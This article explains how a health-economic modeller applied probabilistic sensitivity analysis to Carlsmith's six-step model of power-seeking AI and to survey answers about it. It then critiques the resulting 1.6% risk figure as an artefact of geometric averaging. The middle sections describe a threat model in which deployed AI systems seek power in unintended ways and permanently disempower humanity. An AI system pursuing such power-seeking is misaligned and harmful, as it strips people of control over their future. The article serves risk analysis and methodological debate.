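# Froolow's use of health-economic sensitivity analysis to estimate AI risk

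## How do health economists handle uncertain inputs?

Froolow is the username of a health-economic modeller who posts on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Froolow describes their job as "cost-effectiveness modeller for a large pharmaceutical company" and mentions in a comment that the industry submits such models to regulators. In 2022 they entered a contest for criticism of effective altruism. They complained that the movement's models nearly always left out a systematic analysis of uncertainty, which an introductory health economics textbook would cover.

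Froolow's central tool is probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA), which means running a model many times, drawing every uncertain input from a distribution each time, to see the spread of results. Health economists use PSA to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. Froolow applied it to the risk that an AI permanently disempowers humanity and got a headline figure of 1.6%, whereas multiplying the average survey answers gave 18.7%. Knowing what PSA is normally used for helps in judging whether the lower figure follows.

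### Putting a price on health

A cost-effectiveness model is a calculation, often a large spreadsheet, that follows imaginary patients through two or more treatments and adds up what each treatment costs and how much health it produces. NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the English health service, measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length of life with its quality. A year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years at half of full health. Dividing a new treatment's extra cost by its extra QALYs gives the cost per QALY, which is compared with a threshold, the most the health service is normally willing to pay for one QALY.

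Modellers often turn the comparison into a single sum of money, the net monetary benefit. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* gives the formula as E × λ − C, where E is the health effect, C the cost and λ the threshold. If E and C are the extra effect and extra cost of the new treatment over the old one, a positive result means the new treatment is worth the extra cost.

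In an example with invented numbers, a new drug costs £6,000 more per patient than the old one. Remission is worth 2 QALYs, and 40% of patients on the old drug reach it. Trials of the new drug leave three equally likely remission rates. The cost-effectiveness threshold is £30,000 per QALY.

| Remission rate on the new drug | Extra QALYs per patient | Cost per QALY | Net monetary benefit per patient |
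|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.1 | £60,000 | −£3,000 |
| 55% | 0.3 | £20,000 | £3,000 |
| 65% | 0.5 | £12,000 | £9,000 |

The mean net benefit is £3,000, and there are two chances in three that the drug is worth its price. The health service expects to get 0.3 QALYs for its £6,000, which is £20,000 per QALY. Averaging the cost-per-QALY column instead gives about £30,700, because the one bad case has a huge ratio. That is over the threshold, so the drug wrongly looks like a bad buy. Net benefit avoids this problem because gains and losses in pounds can be added across cases.

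### Drawing every input at once

Real models have dozens of uncertain inputs, most of which can take any value in a range, so a table can't list every combination. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) samples combinations instead.

The modeller begins by giving each input a distribution whose shape suits the kind of quantity it is. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and the usual choice is a beta distribution, which does. Costs cannot fall below zero and tend to have a long tail of expensive cases, which suits a gamma distribution. *Cost-Effectiveness of Radiotherapy and Its Impact on Patient Quality of Life* (2026), a study from Greece, spells out the standard recipe for getting from a mean and a standard deviation (SD) to the distribution:

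- Beta: α = mean × [mean × (1 − mean) / SD² − 1], and β = (1 − mean) × [mean × (1 − mean) / SD² − 1]
- Gamma: shape k = (mean / SD)², and scale θ = SD² / mean

If the new drug's remission rate has a mean of 55% and an SD of 8 percentage points, then α is about 20.7 and β is about 17. This is roughly what someone might believe after seeing 21 of 38 patients go into remission. An extra cost of £6,000 with an SD of £1,500 gives k = 16 and θ = £375.

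These distributions describe uncertainty about an average, not how much patients differ from one another. In *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis*, a task force report on good modelling practice, Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick (2012) distinguish parameter uncertainty (not knowing the right numbers to put into a model) from chance variation between individual patients and from real differences between groups of patients. For example, researchers can know a remission rate of 55% almost exactly even if no doctor can tell which patients will recover.

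Once the distributions are set, a computer draws one value for every input, runs the model with those values, and records the extra cost, the extra QALYs and the net monetary benefit. It then repeats this with new draws. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of guideline-based optimal care for venous leg ulcers in Australia* did this 10,000 times, at a threshold of $64,000 per QALY. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, which took its uncertain remission rates from a pooled analysis of trials, ran a hypothetical cohort of patients through its model 5,000 times.

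The modeller can now read off the mean net benefit, its spread, and the share of runs in which the treatment is worth its price. That share depends on the threshold, so modellers usually plot it against a range of thresholds, producing a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. The invented drug's curve rises in steps. The drug is never worth buying at thresholds below £12,000 per QALY and always worth buying above £60,000. The chance that it is worth buying is one in three between £12,000 and £20,000, and two in three between £20,000 and £60,000.

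Running the model more times reduces the noise from random sampling, but it adds no information about remission rates. If the range assumed for a remission rate is a bad guess, the results still depend on that guess after ten thousand draws.

The simpler alternative is to vary one input at a time. The analyst sets it to its lowest plausible value, then its highest, while holding everything else at the best guess, and sees how far the answer moves. This is a good way to find out which inputs matter, but it doesn't show how likely the extreme values are. It also leaves out combinations of changes, such as the drug being somewhat less effective and somewhat more expensive and the patients being somewhat older. A treatment can pass every single-input test and still fail quite often when several inputs are worse than expected.

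Another reason to prefer PSA is that a single run on best guesses can get the average wrong. In the table above, the middle remission rate gives £3,000, the same as the mean of the three cases, because net benefit rises in a straight line with the remission rate. In many models, though, the relationship is curved. Suppose patients in remission relapse at a constant yearly rate, so that the average length of remission in years is 1 divided by that rate, and the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The average rate of 20% implies 5 years of remission, but the two possible rates imply 10 years and 3.3 years, which average 6.7. Using only the average rate would therefore understate the expected benefit by a quarter. Here, allowing for uncertainty makes the treatment look better, but a curve that bent the other way would make it look worse.

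### What NICE requires

NICE (2022) sets out its rules in a manual for health technology evaluations, last updated in March 2026. The cost-effectiveness estimate that a committee relies on should come from a probabilistic analysis when possible, unless the model is linear. Modellers should not choose distributions "arbitrarily" but must represent the available evidence, and where data are lacking, NICE points to formal methods for eliciting expert judgement. If another distribution is equally plausible, modellers should repeat the analysis with it. The analysis should also reflect any evidence that inputs are correlated. NICE recommends varying one input at a time to find the main drivers of a result, but warns that this becomes "increasingly unhelpful" for showing the inputs' combined effect as the number of inputs grows.

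The threshold is a range, which has run from £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. NICE expects the increase to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines each year. For treatments of very rare diseases, the range starts at £100,000. Companies have to report both the expected result and the chance that their product is cost-effective at the standard range.

Nearly all of this concerns parameter uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has the right parts, connected in the right way. It needs separate handling because every draw in a PSA uses the same structure. NICE asks for separate runs under different plausible structures, and allows modellers to assign probabilities to the structures and average the results if they document the weights.

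Modellers can lack the computer time to handle both kinds of uncertainty. *Probabilistic analysis*, from the documentation for a model used in one technology appraisal, reports that the main results came from fixed inputs because the probabilistic version took too long to run. The assessors thought it more important to represent patients' full sequence of treatments. That seems a reasonable choice, and it shows that even health economists sometimes put getting the structure right ahead of PSA.

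### Why the mean decides

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that expectation is, and much of health economics has followed. Suppose a PSA shows that a drug has a positive mean net benefit with a wide spread. On this view the service should buy it, though someone trained in ordinary statistics might want to wait until the difference between the drugs is statistically significant. *CMA or CEA?* summarises the argument as being that significance tests are arbitrary and have no bearing on the decision.

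Patients need treatment now, so a health service that declines the new drug is choosing the old one. In the invented example, that choice loses £3,000 per patient on average, and the weakness of the evidence does not reduce that loss. *Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 paper on models that predict disease, makes the same point with a statistician choosing between two bus routes. The statistician should take the route with the better central estimate, and might sensibly collect more data on bus times for the next trip.

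The spread of results matters when deciding whether to collect more data. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of information as the expected net benefit of a decision made with the new information minus the expected net benefit of one made without it. For the invented drug, a service that knew the true remission rate in advance would refuse the drug at 45%, getting zero instead of −£3,000, and buy it at the two higher rates, as before. Its average would be (0 + £3,000 + £9,000) / 3 = £4,000, against £3,000 now, so knowing the rate is worth £1,000 per patient. With 10,000 patients to treat, the service should pay at most £10 million to learn the rate, and less for any real trial, which would only narrow the range.

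Resolving uncertainty is worth nothing if no answer would change the decision. Had the worst case been a remission rate of 51%, the drug would have been cost-effective in all three cases and the service could have skipped the trial. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* works through a case close to that. The health programme in its example should avert a net 368 disability-adjusted life years (a measure of lost health), and further research would add an expected 59 by identifying cases where the programme is not worth running. A funder should pay at most $17,800 for that research if it informs only this decision. Briggs and colleagues recommend reporting the value of perfect information, together with acceptability curves, as the best way to present the uncertainty around a decision.

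NICE only partly follows Claxton's rule that the average should determine the decision. According to NICE, its committees will normally be more cautious when they are less certain of the evidence, and above £25,000 per QALY they have to consider the degree of certainty explicitly. They can also fund a promising medicine for up to five years while the missing data are collected. Some of this caution fits the theory, since funding a treatment now can affect whether anyone can run the trial later. Froolow's own practice is closer to Claxton's rule, as Froolow reports working only with expected utility, which is an average.

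### The same tools on a charity model

Froolow first tried to bring these methods to effective altruism in *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022). The paper examined GiveWell, which recommends charities largely based on a cost-effectiveness model. Froolow thought GiveWell explained its individual numbers very well but had no systematic account of how uncertainty about them affected its ranking of charities. Froolow therefore rebuilt the model, which has at least 124 inputs, and applied all of these methods to it.

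Sightsavers (deworming) was the top charity on best-guess inputs, narrowly ahead of HKI (vitamin A supplements) and the Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets). Varying one input at a time revealed at least ten changes that would each put HKI ahead of Sightsavers. The most influential of these inputs were mostly value judgements that no trial can settle, such as how heavily to discount future benefits or how many doublings of a person's income are worth a year of life.

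Some uncertain inputs turned out not to affect how charities ranked. GiveWell was unsure how many further deaths malaria control prevents for each malaria death it prevents, and had mistakenly left this effect out of its figures for the Against Malaria Foundation. Froolow calculated that the ratio would have to exceed 1.44 for the foundation to overtake Sightsavers. From its reading of the research, GiveWell put the upper limit at about 1.0, so correcting the mistake would not have put the foundation ahead.

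In the PSA's 500 runs, Sightsavers was the best charity about a third of the time and HKI another third, with three other charities sharing the rest. Froolow warned readers not to split their donations in those proportions, because a charity that often comes first may do very badly when it doesn't. "Averages are still important!" they wrote, which is also Claxton's rule.

They also estimated what it would be worth to answer some of the open questions. Finding out how the causes of child death had changed since the original vitamin A trials in the places where HKI works was worth about $1 million to GiveWell. They had already divided that figure by ten to allow for GiveWell spreading its money over several charities.

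Froolow did not intend any of these results as advice to donors. They set the range for each input by gut feeling, at 5%, 20% or 50% either side of GiveWell's figure, depending on how well established it seemed. They treated the ends of each range as a 95% confidence interval. They called this a "finger in the air" and asked GiveWell to supply proper distributions before anyone acted on the results.

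In Froolow's probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA), HKI and the Against Malaria Foundation both beat Sightsavers when results were averaged over the runs, reversing the order on best guesses. Froolow suspected that their own handling of the discount rate was the cause. GiveWell used 4%, and Froolow had let the rate vary from 0% to 6%, because 0% seemed just about plausible and 8% did not. That lopsided range had probably been enough to change which charity ranked first. Froolow did not think the range was wrong, but they did say that a modeller can to some extent "choose" what a PSA will show. NICE requires distributions to represent evidence, which guards against this, but the requirement is hard to meet when there is little evidence.

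A commenter asked about using these methods for questions about the long-term future, where data are scarce. Froolow recommended a 2013 paper by Kwakkel and Pruyt, whose first example is the future scarcity of minerals. Froolow said they would follow the paper "almost to the letter" if asked to model scenarios for AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and added that one could not build such a model quickly in Excel.

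## How did Froolow apply the method to Carlsmith's model, and what came out?

Froolow built the AI model in Excel and published it later in 2022. It has six uncertain inputs, far fewer than the charity model. Froolow took most of its structure from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out six claims that together describe an AI takeover by 2070. The claims concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

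| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% |
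| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

This chain is the Carlsmith model. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and had already tested them roughly. He got about 1% using low values for the steps and about 40% using high values. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also tried sampling each step from a range, which narrowed the spread a little, though he warned that this missed some of the correlations between steps. Froolow called this analysis limited and unsystematic, which seems fair, since Carlsmith covered it in two footnotes and did not publish a distribution.

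In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. He moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025 and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. He still put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or disempower humanity in double digits.

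### A prize for changing a funder's mind

Froolow was answering a question set by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes for work that changed its views on AI. One of those views concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do any human job cheaply. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or lose most of its future potential. The fund would pay $500,000 for work that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for work that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

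The 15% was the personal estimate of Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement. He meant it as the odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against. He found Carlsmith's step probabilities reasonable, though he thought the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably change his mind if someone convinced him that those probabilities should be much higher or lower.

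Part of the gap between 15% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from the wording of the question. Carlsmith allowed a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build such systems by 2070, whereas the Future Fund assumed that AGI would arrive. Dropping this first step from Carlsmith's model raises his result to about 8%.

### Asking 42 people

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Froolow searched the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, for models that laid out the steps to catastrophe and put a probability on each. They found eleven sets of probabilities, all using the same structure. One came from Carlsmith's report and the other ten from its reviewers, who had substituted their own numbers. None of these quite answered the Future Fund's question, so Froolow altered the chain of steps and ran a survey to get new probabilities for it.

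Froolow removed the first step of Carlsmith's model because the question was conditional on AGI being invented. They also added a step requiring that nobody had deliberately told the AI to do something catastrophic. The outcome is therefore an out-of-control AI catastrophe, in which an AI permanently disempowers humanity without being told to.

Froolow added the new step, believing that Carlsmith had not separated out-of-control AI from AI that people misuse. Carlsmith's fourth step does separate them, because it counts only power-seeking that comes from problems with a system's objectives. But Froolow worded that step more loosely in the survey, as an AI receiving inputs that give it the power to cause a lot of damage, so the new chain did need some way to exclude misuse. The new step makes a big difference to the result, as the other five average answers alone multiply to about 30%.

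Froolow recruited 42 respondents through the EA Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen described themselves as experts, though some only marginally so. Each step in the model was conditional on the steps before it.

| Step, given that AGI exists | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
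| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

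The averages are geometric means of odds. To calculate one, Froolow turned each probability into odds, averaged the logarithms of the odds and converted the result back into a probability. For answers of 1% and 50%, this gives about 9%, while the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) is 25.5%. Answers of 0% or 100% can't be averaged this way, so Froolow changed them to 1% and 99%.

The experts were more worried, which Froolow attributed to selection, since people who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts on it. Froolow also thought that the fifth step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, explained almost all of the difference between the groups, but this overstated its effect. Replacing the full group's estimate for that step with the experts' 75.9% raises the product of the full group's estimates from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes a little over half of the gap to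 the experts' 29.6%.

Froolow used the full group for the main analysis, partly because there is no objective definition of an expert and partly because the full group's result was closer to the Future Fund's own estimate. The second reason is odd, because the analysis was meant to test that estimate.

Froolow had no special training in survey design and listed several mistakes in the survey. Froolow had not told respondents whether to assume that no other disaster would destroy humanity first, and thought this made the answers slightly too high on average. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways. Some had complicated views, such as that a probability was either high or low but not in between, but the form allowed only one number. The survey also did not make respondents assume that AGI would come by 2070. Seven expected it later, although their answers did not differ significantly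 from the rest.

The bigger limitation is that the probabilities come from a survey of people interested in AI risk. Froolow thought treating that survey as a reliable source was the weakest part of the argument. The table shows what a few dozen such people believed in 2022, and it should not be taken as expert opinion now.

### Drawing one answer per step

Froolow took the sampling method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is that the galaxy has a huge number of stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. People often approach it with the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains by multiplying seven quantities, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life.

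Published estimates of these quantities vary enormously. Sandberg and colleagues collected them, then picked one at random for each quantity and multiplied the picks together to get what they called a synthetic point estimate. They repeated this many times. The mean result was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but about 30% of the results were below one. Someone who took the whole literature seriously should therefore not be very surprised that we see no other civilisations.

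They also give a toy example. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the chance of having none is negligible. If the nine factors vary across their ranges instead, the expected number is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together.

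Froolow thought AI risk had the same features. The answer comes from multiplying conditional probabilities, people's uncertainty about those probabilities can span orders of magnitude, and one outcome is drastically different from all the others. So they applied the method to the survey. The spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers.

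As an invented example, suppose one run drew 98%, 70%, 60%, 90%, 5% and 90%. The product is 1.7%. If the fifth draw had come from someone who answered 80% instead of 5%, the product would have been 27%. With 42 answers to each of six questions, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations, and Froolow sampled 5,000.

One low answer is enough to make a run's result low, and high answers do much less to raise it. In Froolow's example, a typical answer is 60%, and six such answers multiply to about 5%. Changing one of them to 10% divides the result by six, but changing one to 100% only multiplies it by 1.7. The results therefore cluster at the low end, with a tail of much higher ones.

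This is a form of PSA, but the uncertainty in Froolow's model comes from disagreement between people. Surveying ten times as many would measure that disagreement more accurately without reducing it. In a health model, the uncertainty usually reflects the limits of trial data, and a bigger trial would reduce it.

Froolow also sampled directly from the answers instead of from fitted distributions. They tried to fit beta distributions by the standard method, to draw smooth curves through the data, but this produced implausible shapes, possibly because so many answers were extreme. Sampling the answers directly avoids that problem. However, a single run then usually combines the opinions of several people, which treats a person's opinion about one step as unrelated to their opinion about the next.

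### Half the runs below 3%

The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 runs was about 1.6%, which is the headline figure, and the arithmetic mean was about 9.65%. A risk of 1.6% is well below the Future Fund's $1.5 million threshold of 3%, but 9.65% is too high to meet even the $500,000 threshold of 7%. Whether Froolow had found a reason for the fund to change its mind therefore depended heavily on which average was correct.

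Froolow preferred to show the whole distribution rather than have readers focus on either number. More than a third of the runs gave a risk below 1%, and about half gave a risk below 3%. Around one run in twenty gave a risk of 50% or more, and those runs contribute at least 2.5 of the arithmetic mean's 9.65 percentage points.

Froolow treated each run as a possible world and concluded that people probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. They acknowledged that a pessimist could point out from the same results that, if this turned out not to be a low-risk world, the danger would be much greater than people had thought.

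They then repeated the analysis with other inputs:

- **Experts only.** The results were more evenly spread, and the geometric mean of odds was higher than in the main run. Between 35% and 40% of runs fell below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis.
- **Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted.** Froolow set the chance of AGI being invented to 100% and multiplied the odds for the other steps by 1.5, which brought the overall risk into line with the Future Fund's 15%. Again 35% to 40% of runs fell below 3%. Froolow admitted that the adjustment had no methodological justification.
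- **Carlsmith and his reviewers, unadjusted.** Here the outcome was catastrophe by 2070, including the possibility that nobody builds AGI by then. Low-risk results were again much more common than high-risk ones.
- **Almost no uncertainty.** Froolow took Carlsmith's own six numbers and varied each by at most 1%. The results stayed close to his original 5%.

The last of these was a check on the calculation. If the spreadsheet had produced many low-risk results even when the inputs barely varied, it would have contained an error. It did not, so the low-risk results in the other runs come from the spread of the answers. The check cannot show that a spread of opinions is a good measure of how uncertain the risk is. A further run, on a chain shortened to four steps, left the geometric mean of odds largely unchanged.

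### Which kind of world is this?

Froolow mainly advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and less on refining a single overall estimate. Froolow also suggested preparing a strategy for each case. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they might treat AI the way they treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a huge response if something goes wrong.

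To see which research would help most, Froolow compared the answers used in "safe" runs, with a risk below 3%, with those used in "dangerous" runs, with a risk above 35%. Answers about incentives to build AGI were similar in both groups, so learning more about incentives would not help tell the groups apart. The most useful questions were whether someone would deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task and whether an AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. A deliberate catastrophe would be a disaster anyway, so Froolow recommended concentrating on the second question. Froolow thought the world was very likely safe if people had at least a 60% chance of containing a misbehaving AI.

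Froolow was not entirely consistent about this. In the conclusion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, they name the ease of alignment as the best early sign of which world we live in. The comparison can also identify only the steps on which respondents disagreed. If all 42 had been wrong about incentives in the same way, that step would still have looked unimportant.

Froolow suggested that the value of information here could be trillions of dollars, because a low-risk world would not need to build expensive safety infrastructure. They did not calculate this from a specific decision and the payoffs of each option, as they had for GiveWell. The suggestion also fits poorly with their advice that individuals needed to change little. They argued that many cheap ways of reducing the risk were not yet being used and would be cost-effective whether the risk was 1%, 10% or 100%. Knowing the true risk would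 not change decisions about whether to use them. It could matter a great deal for a decision about something as expensive as holding back AGI, so the claim about trillions depends on whether anyone is seriously considering such measures.

Froolow considered a 1.6% risk uncomfortably high. They wrote that if a doctor told them donating bone marrow to save a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of death, they would have to think very hard about it.

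FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) then launched a smaller contest, with $225,000 in prizes, partly so that people who had started work for the Future Fund's competition would still publish it. The contest drew 135 entries, and Froolow's won one of two $25,000 third prizes. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries. They had liked some entries for arguing clearly for a conclusion they disagreed with.

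## Does uncertainty lower the risk, or does the choice of average?

A probability can't be more than 1, so when uncertain probabilities are multiplied, no later step can raise a product that an earlier step has made small. Froolow thought people misjudge this and expect a pessimistic guess at one step and an optimistic guess at another to cancel out. Froolow compared the chain of steps to a knockout tournament, which the best team often fails to win because a single defeat puts it out.

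They gave a small example in the comments. Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%, so three of the four are below 1%. Their arithmetic mean is about 3.2%, and their geometric mean is about 1%.

Froolow is right that anyone who picked one of the four combinations at random would probably get a low risk, and that a single best guess doesn't show this. But it doesn't follow that uncertainty lowers the risk itself.

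### Sampling leaves the mean alone

In the example, each step has an average probability of 18%. Multiplying the two averages, which ignores the uncertainty, gives 3.24%, exactly the same as the mean of the four combinations.

When uncertain quantities are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, whether there are two quantities or six. Low products are more common than high ones, but the high ones are far enough above the mean to balance them. Froolow's spreadsheet drew the answer for each step separately, so its steps were independent even if the respondents' real opinions were not.

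PSA can change a model's average when the model is curved, as with the relapse rates earlier. Carlsmith's chain isn't curved, since doubling the probability of any one step doubles the result. Running thousands of simulations should therefore leave the mean unchanged, apart from random noise.

One commenter noticed this and asked Froolow to multiply the arithmetic means of the survey answers without sampling. The result was 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the 5,000 runs. Froolow attributed the small gap to missing survey answers, though noise could also explain it.

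| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step by arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Simulate 5,000 runs, then take their arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds of the same runs | 1.6% |

The risk estimate barely changes between the second and third rows, where the simulation is added. Both big drops come from switching to a different kind of average.

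The geometric mean of odds of N probabilities p₁ to p_N is G / (1 + G), where G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_N)^(1/N) and each oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ).

Froolow's computer could not take a 5,000th root, so the 1.6% is an approximation. Averaging the logarithms, as a commenter suggested, would have avoided the problem.

The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to answers near 0% or 100%. Froolow chose it because an arithmetic mean treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly the same opinion. For answers of 50%, 90% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is about 80% and the geometric mean of odds is about 91%. Most survey answers about individual steps were high, so the geometric mean of odds raised the averages and produced 18.7%. The simulated products were mostly close to zero, so it lowered their average and produced 1.6%. Comparing those two numbers therefore makes the effect of uncertainty look larger than it is.

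The simulation does show the shape of the distribution. Nobody could have learnt from the averages alone that half of the runs would fall below 3%.

### A good bet refused

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the prizes, argued in the comments that the geometric mean gives the wrong odds for a bet. For example, you might win a bet if two coins both land heads, where one coin is fair and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with no way of telling which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and since the two cases are equally likely, it is 25% overall.

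Now suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. At a 25% chance of winning, you gain $5 on average, so you should accept. The geometric mean of odds puts your chance at about 9%, which implies an average loss of about $11, so anyone who relied on it would turn down a profitable bet. (Rheingans-Yoo gave the figure as 9.85%, but that is the odds before converting them back into a probability.)

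The example has the same structure as the Carlsmith model. It has two steps that must both happen, and there is uncertainty about one of them. It also matches the Future Fund's question, because the fund had defined its probabilities as betting odds. Froolow replied that the contest rules allowed other conceptions of probability. Froolow had also offered a defence based on a different kind of bet, but withdrew it when questioned.

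Another commenter found that the overall risk can't be 1.6% if Froolow's distribution is right. Froolow reported a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the overall risk. Froolow also reported a 13% chance of a risk between 3% and 7%, which adds at least 0.13 × 0.03, or about 0.4 percentage points. Together these put the overall risk just above 3%, before counting any of the worlds between 7% and 35%.

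### Why the Fermi paradox is different

Froolow said the idea clicked for them because of an example in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a discussion of the Fermi paradox paper. God flips a coin. On heads He makes 10 billion alien civilisations, and on tails He makes none. The average is 5 billion, but as Slate Star Codex put it, "the mean is meaningless" in this case. Nobody should be surprised to see an empty sky, because it just means the coin landed tails.

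But the mean here is a number of civilisations, and the question is whether there are any. If N is the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N), which is close to 1 when N is tiny and practically zero when N is 100. Because this chance falls so steeply as N rises, calculating it from the average N gives a very different answer from calculating it for each possible N and averaging the results.

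Sandberg and colleagues explain in a footnote that the second method is correct. They take the ordinary mean of e^(−N) over the whole distribution of N, then use the share of cases with N below 1 as a close approximation. When they replaced the published guesses with their own assessment of the science, the mean number of civilisations was 27 million and the median was 0.32, with a 52% chance that N was below 1. They wanted the mean probability that we are alone, and the mean of N is a poor guide to that.

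Froolow's model already outputs the probability of the event in question, so there is no further curve to apply. The AI counterpart of "are we alone?" is "does the catastrophe happen?", and the probability that it does is the mean of the simulated risks, 9.65%. The commenter who calculated the 2.66% said that if God flips a coin to decide whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, then the risk is 18%, and "taking the mean is perfectly fine".

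The paper on the Fermi paradox therefore doesn't support throwing away the arithmetic mean. It supports taking the mean of the right quantity.

### When geometric averages make sense

The geometric mean of odds still has a serious argument behind it, which Froolow was relying on. Jaime Sevilla had argued on the EA Forum that it should be the default for pooling several people's forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and barely changes if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, so it reflects some of the insider's information.

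The geometric mean of odds has also done well in tests. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of pooling 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions and found that it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A forum user, Simon M, ran a similar test on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The geometric mean did slightly better there, with a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean.

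Part of the case for geometric pooling is theoretical. If everyone agrees on how strongly a new piece of evidence should count, pooling their odds geometrically gives the same result whether they pool before or after updating on it. Arithmetic averages lack this property. According to a result described in *support for geometric pooling*, they also can't in general match the conclusion of someone who treats each expert's opinion as evidence and updates on it by Bayes' rule.

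*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97% when it should be 100%. Scaling the figures up to 100% makes the probability of the first event depend on whether anyone asked about the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. Forecasters may also have been too cautious in the tests, which would favour any method that produces more extreme answers. Sevilla checked this on the Metaculus data by pushing both methods' answers towards 0% or 100% by whatever amount worked best. The methods then tied on the Brier score, but the geometric mean stayed ahead on a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

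Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper, was among the doubters. He worried about using the pooled number to make decisions. Suppose the choice is between a sure 10 points and a gamble that pays 500, and one expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success while another gives it 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 points using the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, so it beats the sure 10, but only 5 points using the geometric mean of 1%. If the second expert says 0.0000001% instead, the geometric mean makes the gamble a bad choice even with a prize a thousand times larger. Ord thought this was crazy, given that one of the two experts still says 10%.

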